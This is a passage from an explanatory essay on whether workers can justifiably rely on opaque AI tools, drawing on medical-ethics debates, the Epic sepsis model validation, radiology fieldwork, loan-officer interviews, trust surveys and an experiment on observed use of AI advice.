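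A physician can usually also act on her doubts. The nurse may have to follow the hospital's threshold even when she disagrees, and a clerk whose manager counts each time he overrides the tool has a reason to stop overriding it. Telling them that the final decision is theirs makes them responsible for it without giving them the power to act on their doubts, which Verghese and colleagues took for granted.

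Contact with the patient can give a doctor evidence that the model doesn't have. In AMA's *AI cannot—and must not—replace the physician's caring touch*, Verghese insists that medicine must keep room for observation and physical examination. An insurance clerk who reads the same file that went into the model, and never speaks to the claimant, has much less to add. She can still notice a mistake in the file, but an employer that wants her independent judgement has to give her time to call the claimant.

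Chatbots fit the scheme less well than risk scores do. A risk score gives only a prediction, which somebody else must explain and act on, but a chatbot can give a prediction, an explanation and a decision in one reply. If the buyer asks whether to end the supply contract, it may predict that the supplier will fail, explain why and recommend giving notice. She can keep these steps partly separate by asking only for the termination clauses and their page numbers, checking them against the contract, and deciding for herself what her firm should do.

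## Is proof that a tool works enough, without knowing how it works?

A good track record can justify using a tool whose reasoning nobody can follow, if the record comes from cases like the ones the tool will be used on. The record is much weaker evidence that the tool is right about any particular case.

Philosophers and doctors, writing mostly about medicine, disagree about how far such a record can replace understanding. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the papers span. They also complain that many papers treat tools nobody can follow as if they made decisions by themselves. The nurse using the ward score still makes the decision, and she needs to know whether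 the score's past successes are a good enough reason to act on it.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on results in 2019. His main argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Doctors rightly prescribe some treatments that nobody can explain, because trials have shown that they help.
2. A tool that nobody can explain can also pass careful tests.
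3. If it has passed them, its opacity alone is no reason to refuse it.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) reports London's examples, including aspirin, which physicians prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, a mood stabiliser whose workings are still uncertain. London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show the theory was false.

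London also argues that if the opaque tool is more accurate, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss some diagnoses it could have made. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for those missed diagnoses (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). Patients may agree with him. The same paper cites a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings.

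Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that requiring explainable models can mean accepting lower accuracy. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. That is true, but a hospital chooses among existing products. In the pneumonia project, the readable model was about as accurate as the neural networks, and the computer scientist Rudin argues that this is common.

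The first premise of London's main argument is hard to dispute, but the second is more demanding than it looks, because the tests have to match the use. London accepts this and would restrict each tool to the specific decision it has been tested on. He sees the asthma case as a failure to do that, because nobody had tested whether the model could choose whom to send home.

### Believing an output and acting on it

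In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use a version of reliabilism to explain when it is reasonable to believe an opaque tool. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without studying optics. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it gets the dose right most of the time, the staff are justified in believing that the next dose is right, even though they cannot follow the calculation.

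Durán and Jongsma draw on earlier work on computer simulations to list four ways of establishing that a program is reliable without following its steps. Engineers can compare the program's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or only the way they built the model. They can also look at where similar programs have succeeded and failed, and ask experts in the field for their judgement.

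Durán and Jongsma doubt that an added explanation could replace such evidence. Suppose the company adds a second program that displays the measurements behind each ward score. The nurse now needs a reason to believe the second program, and if it is also too complex to follow, she is no better off. This is a fair objection to explanations from a separate program, but it does not apply to a scorecard that she can add up on paper. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent. They first claim that reliabilism does not require seeing a tool's inner workings, but later call seeing them necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that seeing them helps.

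They do not conclude that a reliable output is enough to justify an action. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the algorithm, but they disagree about which risk to take with the baby, and a record of accurate warnings cannot settle that disagreement.

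### What a physician owes the patient

Chan thinks that even a reliable tool leaves the physician short of something. His argument has three premises.

1. Physicians must give care that is effective and respects the patient's dignity and autonomy.
2. Such care requires them to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.
3. A physician who simply passes on the output of a black box cannot explain it.

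Chan concludes that physicians should not use black boxes in this way. He takes the first premise from the American Medical Association's code of ethics. He supports the second by arguing that a patient who hears the reasons for a serious diagnosis is less likely to deny it, can choose better between treatments, and is more motivated to continue an unpleasant one. He cites evidence that patients are more likely to keep to a treatment when the doctor answers all their questions. But a doctor can answer most questions about an illness without knowing how a tool calculates, so this evidence only partly supports his second premise.

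He allows two exceptions. One is for consenting patients who are so ill that they have little to lose. The other is what he calls "co-pilot" use, in which the tool suggests something the physician had not thought of and she can then confirm it from her own knowledge. He compares this to using a spellchecker. The second exception would cover much office work, including the buyer's contract summaries, but not the ward score, because the nurse has to act on a prediction before she can confirm it.

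Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe a conflict between two of a doctor's duties. They assume that AI systems will eventually outperform doctors, and conclude that doctors will then have a duty to follow them, much as a general practitioner should follow a specialist. But patient-centred medicine also expects doctor and patient to decide together, using information they both understand.

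Bjerring and Busch give the example of a patient called Mary. A network that uses hundreds of variables puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only cite the network's track record. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment she would prefer. The doctor can tell her the side effects and the predicted chances of success, but not why the network ranked her preferred treatment so much lower. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she cannot make a properly informed choice.

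Mary's first question may have no answer in ordinary medicine either. Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors diagnose some illnesses as idiopathic, meaning nobody knows the cause, and reach other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. Patients still give valid consent to treatment. Her second question is more troubling. A doctor who recommends one operation over another can normally point to a reason, such as a trial that compared the two or a feature of this patient's tumour. If nobody can point to a reason for the network's ranking, Mary has to accept a life-changing operation based only on the network's general record. Bjerring and Busch have a good case here, though they admit their example is extreme and many medical AI systems will be less opaque.

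### Is a black box like lithium?

Chan also answers London's comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes it may not know how it works, but she knows that her patient has unstable moods, what sort of people took part in the trials, and how often the drug helped them. She therefore knows which facts led her to prescribe it, but she would not know which facts about the patient led an opaque tool to recommend a treatment. Bjerring and Busch similarly reply that a network might combine someone's education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy into a single factor that means nothing to a doctor or a patient.

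Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a tool's training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. If the supplier discloses who those people were, this removes part of the difference between tools and drugs, but not all of it. Everyone in the treatment group of a lithium trial took lithium, so the trial tests the treatment the doctor is about to prescribe. A tool gives different advice to different patients, and a test measures how often its advice was right across all of them. Its record is therefore more like a consultant's than a drug's, and patients expect a consultant to give reasons.

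Results from a drug trial may also carry over to new places more easily than results from tests of an AI model. One paper in the review by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat specialist doctors during training. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen treat this as a problem of data quality that an explanation would not have solved. They are probably right, but the case still weakens the comparison with lithium, because lithium's effect does not depend on a hospital's lighting. A hospital can reasonably prescribe lithium based on trials done elsewhere, but it should be more cautious about trusting a model on that basis.

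### How a less accurate tool could do more good

Hatherley and colleagues accept that accuracy matters, but object that London considers only the tool's accuracy, when patients are affected by the decisions of a doctor who may ignore the tool. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Hatherley and colleagues say it is more common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque.

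Some invented figures show how this could reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose doctors on their own make the right decision in 70 of 100 cases. An opaque tool is right in 90 and a readable one in 85. If doctors follow a tool in a fraction f of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise decide as they would have done alone, then

right decisions per 100 = f × (tool's score) + (1 − f) × 70

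Doctors make 80 right decisions if they follow the opaque tool half the time, and 83.5 if they follow the readable tool nine times in ten. With these scores, the readable tool leads to more right decisions if doctors follow it more than a third more often than the opaque one.

The conclusion depends on how doctors behave. If they followed both tools equally often, the opaque one would produce better results because it is more accurate. The readable tool could do even worse if its clear reasoning persuaded doctors to accept its mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate tool may produce better results under some conditions, and they don't measure how often those conditions hold.

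London can answer this objection because he also wants trials to measure patient outcomes before hospitals adopt a tool. The results of such a trial would already include the effects of how doctors behaved. If patients did better with the opaque tool even though their doctors sometimes ignored it, the objection would be much weaker. It is still a strong objection to buying a tool based only on its accuracy.

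### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Both sides have mostly assumed that somebody knows how reliable the tool is. Bjerring and Busch stipulate this. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane is most troubled that the performance of the new models is still largely unknown. He would worry less about opacity than about how often the models are wrong over time.

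The Epic Sepsis Model shows why. Epic supplies electronic health records, and its model uses them to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Early warning is valuable because 12.5% to 15% of patients admitted with sepsis die in hospital (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*). Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published a test of it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

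External validation means testing a model on people or cases from a place other than where it was built. A model can score well where it was built by picking up local habits, such as the way one hospital orders blood tests, that may be no use elsewhere. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan used existing records to compare the Epic sepsis model's predictions with what had happened to the patients. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports.

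The model scored 0.63 on the ranking measure used earlier for the pneumonia models; guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues describe this as substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently gave false alarms. So in every 1,000 stays, the model would miss about 47 of the roughly 70 that involve sepsis.

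Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, conceded that the company's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment, and the researcher considered these too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. Both figures may therefore be correct under their own definitions. But a nurse wants to know whether the alarm will sound while there is still time to treat the patient, and a figure based on billing codes may not show that.

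The case partly supports London's argument. The researchers found a serious weakness by comparing predictions with outcomes, without needing an explanation of the model. But his argument requires testing before a tool is widely used, and hundreds of hospitals had installed this model before the study appeared. The study also covers only the model's performance in 2018 and 2019. A hospital with a later version needs results for that version, based on a definition of sepsis that its own doctors accept. Results from one hospital, good or bad, may also not hold at another. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

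### The same alarm on two wards

Even a tool that performs identically everywhere can give alarms that deserve very different responses. Suppose a hospital has an alarm that sounds for 90% of the patients who will get worse (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who won't (its specificity). The hospital installs it on two wards with 1,000 patients each. On the first, which takes very ill people, 200 will get worse. On the second, which takes people after routine operations, only 20 will.

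| | Very ill patients | Routine patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will get worse | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Correct silences | 720 | 882 |
| Alarms that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

On the first ward, a nurse who hears the alarm should expect the patient to get worse. On the second, she should expect a false alarm. The tool has not changed, but the second ward has so many healthy patients that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the few sick patients do. If p is the share of patients who will get worse, the general formula is

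share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A supplier could truthfully advertise the tool as 90% accurate on both wards, but that figure hides the difference between them. Accuracy can also make a useless tool look better than a useful one. On the routine ward, a broken alarm that never sounded would be 98% accurate, because 980 of every 1,000 patients there need no alarm.

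An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. On the routine ward, a patient with an alarm is nearly eight times as likely to get worse as the average patient. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, all 116 will take the nurses almost ten hours and lead them to 18 patients who need help, or about half an hour for each of the 18. Many hospitals would accept that much checking, but they would not start strong treatment for all 116 patients.

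The same thing can happen in an office. If the buyer's firm tests a tool for spotting risky contracts on a batch that had already ended in disputes, most of its warnings will be right, but most may be wrong when she runs it on a year of routine contracts. These calculations are also optimistic, because they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new place, where conditions may be worse, as the images were in the Thai hospital.

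### When counting results is enough

Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, use the term outcome reasoning for judging an algorithm by its results and ignoring how it works. They trace its popularity to the way developers compare algorithms, which is to run them all on the same fixed data and rank them by an agreed score. An algorithm that fails in such a contest does no harm, since its developer can adjust it and try again. At work, failures have consequences. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore propose four conditions for relying on results alone:

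- people can measure how the predictions turn out;
- they can change the algorithm quickly enough when it does badly;
- they can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime;
- they can live with an algorithm that may conflict with what they believe.

An online shop's product recommendations normally meet all four conditions. The shop can see what customers buy, and a poor suggestion costs it very little. But whether proof that a tool works is enough can depend on whose interests are at stake. A trading firm with large reserves may be content to judge an algorithm by its profits. A family that invests its savings with the same algorithm may be unable to absorb the losses, and may want to know whether the trades fit its ethical views.

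The ward score meets these conditions only in part. The hospital can compare scores with outcomes, but the comparison becomes harder once nurses act on the score. If a nurse calls the doctor because of a 72 and the patient recovers, the hospital may record a false alarm even though the score saved him. The hospital also depends on the supplier to change the model, and patients can tolerate unnecessary checks far better than missed emergencies. On a strict reading, failing even one condition rules out relying on results alone. Rodu and Baiocchi allow for conditions that are partly met, which seems wiser here. The hospital could use the score to add checks, where errors do little harm, but not let a low score cancel the checks that nurses already make.

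### One patient

A tool's average results are the right evidence for decisions that cover many cases. A hospital that has results from its own wards can choose between two tools, estimate how many alarms its staff will have to answer, and decide that a nurse should look at every patient who sets one off, all without knowing which alarms will be false.

If the nurse knew only that the alarm had sounded on the routine ward, her best estimate of the chance that the man in bed four will get worse would be 16%. But she also knows that he has lung disease, and the average may not apply to people like him. Suppose the tool is right about 850 of 900 patients without lung disease and 50 of 100 patients with it. It is then 90% accurate overall, but right only half the time for patients with lung disease.

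The hospital should count results for lung patients separately. It could then count only those over eighty, and then only those who have also just had surgery. Each step makes the group more like the man in bed four but leaves fewer past patients in it. Eventually there may be only three or four, too few to give a useful rate. A record always describes a group, so somebody has to judge which group to place this patient in.

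The record also cannot show that something has gone wrong today. Suppose a loose sensor has recorded the man's pulse as 150. The score's past results may include some faulty readings, but they cannot show that this is one of them. If the nurse knows that the score uses pulse, she can check the reading by taking his pulse herself, without understanding the network. If she counts 80 beats a minute, she has good reason to set the score aside until someone fixes the sensor, however often the score has been right before.

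## How do people at work deal with tools they cannot see into?

A nurse can check a pulse monitor without seeing inside it by taking the pulse by hand. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, making a similar check on an AI tool in one department of a US hospital. In two other departments, radiologists mostly ignored the results of their AI tools, which were just as opaque.

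### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues studied a large teaching hospital in a major US city, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. Because the radiologists were also teaching, they often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees, so the researchers heard doubts that a written diagnosis would leave out. Many of the cases did not involve AI. In an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) reported that about a third of the 500 or so diagnoses she had observed by then did.

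Each department used one AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had good published test results and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, so the researchers could see whether the result changed anyone's mind. The tools stayed the same throughout, because US regulators approve a fixed version and the supplier needs new approval to update it.

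| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist examines | A CT scan, which shows the chest in thin slices | A mammogram of eight images | One x-ray of a child's hand |
| What the tool adds | A circle around a suspicious spot | A small shape on a suspicious spot | An age in years and months, marked normal or abnormal |
| How often the two agreed | In a minority of cases | Infrequently | In about a third of cases |
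| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the spot closely, and often change the diagnosis | Glance at the spot and dismiss it | Look at the x-ray again and keep the first opinion |

Disagreement was therefore normal in all three departments, and at first it made the radiologists less certain. The tools' results came without the reasons a colleague could give. One breast radiologist was puzzled that the tool had marked some calcifications, tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, but not others that looked identical to her. A radiologist who assessed bone age wondered whether she was the one who couldn't read the x-rays.

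### Checking the scan instead of the tool

The lung radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. This is hard because a scan can contain hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone. When the tool circled a spot that a radiologist had not reported, she zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A white circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly is more likely to be a nodule. She changed the contrast to judge how dense the spot was and opened the patient's earlier scans to see whether it had grown.

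Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices", but the radiologist was examining the scan. She used the same methods she used without AI to find out whether there was anything at the spot the network had circled, and never learned why the network had circled it.

The results often changed the diagnosis. The tool circled three spots that one radiologist had not reported. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another rejected two circles after recognising parts of the bone that can look like nodules, and checking them made him more confident in his diagnosis. When a technical fault stopped the tool, a third radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She finished the diagnosis without the tool, but reluctantly, because it had sometimes found nodules she had missed.

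This kind of checking works because a circle on a scan marks a specific place for the radiologist to examine. The ward score doesn't show the nurse where to look. A 72 could come from the pulse, last night's blood test or any combination of measurements, so she has to examine the whole patient.

### Why the other departments did not do the same

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent an average of less than three minutes on each. One extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. The tool often marked scars, or calcifications that had not changed for years, which the radiologist had already noticed and judged harmless. After years of such marks, most of the radiologists only glanced at them, and one said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

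The radiologists could not make much use of the absence of a mark either. One explained that if a spot worried her, she could not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it. They found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was dangerous than to find it. To judge the danger, they compared its shape, edges and density with the patient's history, and a mark on the image gave them little help with that.

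Dismissing most of the marks may have been reasonable. Few people who come for routine screening have cancer, so even a good tool will produce many false alarms, as on the routine ward in the previous section. But a radiologist who dismisses marks at a glance risks dismissing correct ones too. The absence of a mark could also be useful. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged from the new images that it was harmless. Relying on the tool might have spared the patient the second visit, though only years of follow-up could confirm that the spot was benign.

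The breast tool's presence in the hospital is weak evidence that radiologists wanted it. Lebovitz and colleagues note that in 2003 the US government required insurers to pay for AI in breast screening, and that breast imaging centres across the country then bought such tools.

The bone-age radiologists assess whether a child's skeleton is developing normally by comparing an x-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. They considered this fairly simple, and they had been enthusiastic about the tool. But it gave ages such as "6 years 4 months", more precise than anything they could read from the textbook. One radiologist judged a boy to be between eight and nine, and the tool put him close to ten. She went back to the x-ray and the textbook to find out why. Unlike the lung radiologists, she had no further slices to examine. She saw only what she had seen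 before and kept her own answer.

She and her colleagues wanted to know which bones the tool was using, because they would have objected if it relied on the wrist. Technology existed that could map the parts of an x-ray that mattered most for the result, but the hospital had not installed it. Such a map could have settled the argument about the wrist if it accurately reflected the network's calculation.

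Many of the disagreements over bone age at Urbanside may have made no difference to treatment, even though they damaged the radiologists' confidence in the tool. The radiologists were comparing ages as well as verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal", and bone ages of eight and a half and nearly ten could both be normal for the same child. Published studies had found that the tool matched radiologists more than 95% of the time, but those studies compared only the verdicts.

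### What one hospital can show

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists questioned their tool in this way: it reduced their uncertainty, they had more time for each case than the breast radiologists, and CT scans gave them more to examine. Seniority and attitudes to AI do not seem to explain the difference, because neither varied much with how people used the tools. But the researchers could not separate the three reasons, because the three departments they observed differed in many ways at once. The lung radiologists were also under pressure to work fast, so having more time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

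The study also cannot show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses. The researchers could see whether a radiologist considered a result, but without long-term health records, they could not tell whether she was right to accept or reject it. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that people who routinely adopt a tool's results may reproduce its errors.

They go further than their evidence when they describe the other two departments as close to automation. That would be fair if the radiologists had accepted the results without thinking. In most of the cases described, the radiologists ignored the results and kept their own opinions, so they still made the decisions themselves but took a little longer.

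The researchers also use their findings to argue that a good track record is not enough. A leader of AI research at the hospital had told them that users need no explanation as long as they can see that a tool performs well. Good published results did not persuade many of these radiologists, though the study does not settle whether they should have. The same doctors did care about track records when they knew the person involved. Lebovitz describes a breast radiologist who took a difficult case to a colleague partly because that colleague called back only 6% of her patients for further tests, far better than the department's average. Nobody had shown the radiologists comparable figures for the tool on their own patients.

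Urbanside is also a well-funded hospital with leading specialists, who could form an opinion before they saw the tool's result. Staff who are less experienced or who see the result first might accept more of the tool's results. The researchers observed the tools in 2019, and newer ones may produce fewer false alarms or show more of their evidence. The rates of disagreement therefore probably don't apply elsewhere. The more useful finding is that people with the same kind of opaque tool behaved differently depending on what else they could examine and how much time they had.

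### Bankers and police officers

*When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of four groups at an investment bank that used software to process and analyse data. It found that the groups validated their financial analyses in two distinct ways. Anthony uses "black boxing" to mean trusting a tool without understanding how it works. In this sense, a tool can be a black box to a banker who could have learned how it worked but never did. Publishing more information about the tool would not help such a banker unless something also made him read it.

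When the Dutch police used an algorithm to predict where crimes would occur, they dealt with the black-box problem by having intelligence officers translate the predictions for police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg and colleagues, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the algorithm. An earlier paper by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, describes this translation work as a new occupation that emerged after the police introduced the predictions.

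A police manager can question an intelligence officer more easily than an algorithm. But if the officer cannot follow the algorithm either, he has to base his explanation on something else, such as his local knowledge. Suppose the algorithm predicts burglaries in a certain street, and he tells the manager that the street has poor lighting and a quick route to the motorway. This may be true and useful for planning a patrol, but the algorithm may have used neither fact. The same problem arose for the physician who explains a patient's condition when she cannot explain the model's score. The officer should make clear whether he is explaining the risk in the street or how the algorithm reached its prediction, because the manager might otherwise take his local knowledge as confirmation that the prediction is sound.

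### Answering for a decision the tool has made

Unlike the lung radiologists, many workers cannot reject a result after checking it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who had all used their AI system for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management roles or in jobs that software helped to manage. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where each person demonstrated the system.

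The six healthcare workers were all doctors who made the final decision themselves and wanted help checking the tool's results. One radiologist, for example, wanted the tool to warn him when a scan was of poor quality or when a patient's data did not match the training data. With those warnings, he would know which results to doubt, even without an explanation of how the network worked.

Experience also affected what the doctors needed. Experts wanted a brief signal to compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from, but the systems showed everyone the same thing. One physician said the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she developed her judgement in other ways and learned to use the tools afterwards. The lung radiologists at Urbanside had also learned to read scans without depending on AI, and they relied on that skill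 in their checks. A trainee who starts with the tool's answer may find that skill harder to acquire.

The five finance workers were in a weaker position. Their banks used automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans, and the workers had to explain the decisions to customers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers thought it unfair when the system refused customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers had little opportunity to record such circumstances in the system or change the result.

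Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", where the worker has to answer for a decision the system made. Checking the decision does not solve the problem, because a branch manager who concludes that a refusal is wrong may be unable to overrule it. Knowing the reasons would still help her, because she could tell the customer what to change before applying again. The complexity of the model may not be the only obstacle. If the bank knows which factors count against an applicant, it could tell its staff.

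Authority can also shift to a tool without any formal rule. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team treats the AI's recommendation as the starting point, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why. He is free to overrule it, but agreeing is less work. Dissenters also have to argue against the recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these situations are. Every healthcare worker interviewed had a tool that gave advice, every finance worker had one that made decisions, and every worker in the management group had one whose output people were expected to follow. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the tool's role from that of the occupation. A bank whose system only advised its loan officers would be a useful comparison.

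### Chatbots and unchecked answers

Evidence about everyday chatbot use comes mostly from surveys, in which people describe their own behaviour. One of the largest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), which the University of Melbourne produced with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including over 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Among employees, 58% intentionally used AI at work, and a third used it weekly or daily.

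The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI.

The first figure counts the people who accept AI answers unchecked, not the share of answers that go unchecked. Suppose that 100 workers each receive 100 answers. The figure would be 66% if 66 of them each accepted a single answer unchecked, which is fewer than 1% of all the answers. It would also be 66% if those workers never checked anything, and then at least 66% of the answers would go unchecked. The risk also depends on what the answers are for. The buyer could lose far more by accepting a chatbot's account of a termination clause than by accepting its suggestion for a politer opening to an email.

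The figure for mistakes has a different weakness, because workers can report only the mistakes they know about. Someone who never checks will find fewer of them, so a careful worker could report more mistakes than a careless one. The two figures also do not show that the unchecked answers caused the mistakes, since a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

Even with these reservations, the survey suggests the opposite problem to the one at Urbanside, where most radiologists in two departments ignored their tools. How the tools fit into the work may explain part of the difference. A radiologist had already formed an opinion when she saw the tool's result, so the tool added a step, and ignoring it saved time. The buyer uses a chatbot to avoid reading forty pages, so she has no opinion of her own for the summary to contradict, and accepting it saves time. Pressure to work quickly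 could therefore lead to underreliance in one job and overreliance in another. Neither the fieldwork nor the survey tested this explanation directly.

Some workers also use AI in ways they think their employers would object to. According to Melbourne Business School's summary of the survey, almost half of those who use AI at work admit to using it inappropriately. That could include breaking a company rule or failing to check an answer.

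Surveys may understate such behaviour because people hesitate to admit it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites research by Ling and colleagues, who found that people under-reported their use of AI even in a university survey, where little was at stake. It also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians judged descriptions of other physicians and rated those who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills. Workers who expect this reaction have a reason to hide their use, whether or not they understand the tool.

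### Being seen to follow the AI

Almog tested whether the fear of being judged changes how people use AI advice. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to classify blurred pictures into 16 categories such as "bear" and "boat". Each worker sorted 50 pictures. They chose a category first and then saw an AI recommendation. If it differed from their choice, they could keep their answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

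The job paid $10, and the workers knew that 30% of them would get an offer to repeat it for $20, with the choice based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. Almog randomly divided them into three groups. In the first, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. In the second, she would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group was like the second, except that Almog told the workers he had assured the specialist of their good records on the platform. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the job with the same kind of AI help.

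Workers whose use of the AI was private switched their answers on 30.5% of the pictures, or about 15 out of 50. When the specialist could see their switches, the rate fell to 26.2%, or about 13 pictures, and final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at deciding when to switch. The assurance about their records did not help.

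Opacity cannot explain this difference, because every group received the same unexplained recommendations. Something other than observation also held workers back. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time. Even those whose choices were private fell about six percentage points short of that, more than twice the loss from being observed. They may have been too confident in their own judgment or reluctant to accept an answer without a reason, but comparing the groups cannot show which.

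Almog describes the effect of observation with a simple model. Let p be a worker's confidence that her own answer is right, and κ (kappa) the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalise switching, she will switch only when

p < κ − λ

where λ (lambda) is the penalty, measured in accuracy. Suppose that κ is 85% and she is 80% sure of her own answer. Switching would improve her chance of being right by five percentage points. But if she expects a penalty worth ten points, her threshold drops to 75%, and she keeps the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

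The workers seemed to fear that switching would make them look unsure of themselves. After the task, Almog let them choose one quality for their public feedback: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. He told some of them that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, and they were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence. The instructions had warned them that heavy use of AI might worry future employers, which probably strengthened this fear, but the warning did not tell them which quality to choose.

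Their fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, and paid them partly according to how accurate a highly rated partner turned out to be. On average, they treated three extra switches to the AI as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Some penalty could be sensible, because a worker who seldom needs to switch may be better at recognising the pictures, and 50 pictures give only a rough measure of accuracy. But the penalty still disadvantaged workers who had used good advice.

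Sorting blurred pictures for a stranger is very different from reading a mammogram or deciding on a loan, so the size of the effect could easily differ in a permanent job, and so could its direction. The recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues works in a team where people have to defend a decision to depart from the AI, so being observed probably pushes him towards accepting its advice. In Almog's model this corresponds to a negative λ, which also reduces accuracy, because the worker switches to the AI's answer even when her own is more likely to be right. Recording how often staff overrule a tool may therefore change how often they do it.

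## Do the explanations that tools give show what really happened?

The bone-age radiologists at Urbanside wanted to know whether their tool relied on the child's wrist. They could have learned this from an explanation only if it was faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. An explanation can be clear and make medical sense but still describe something the tool did not do.

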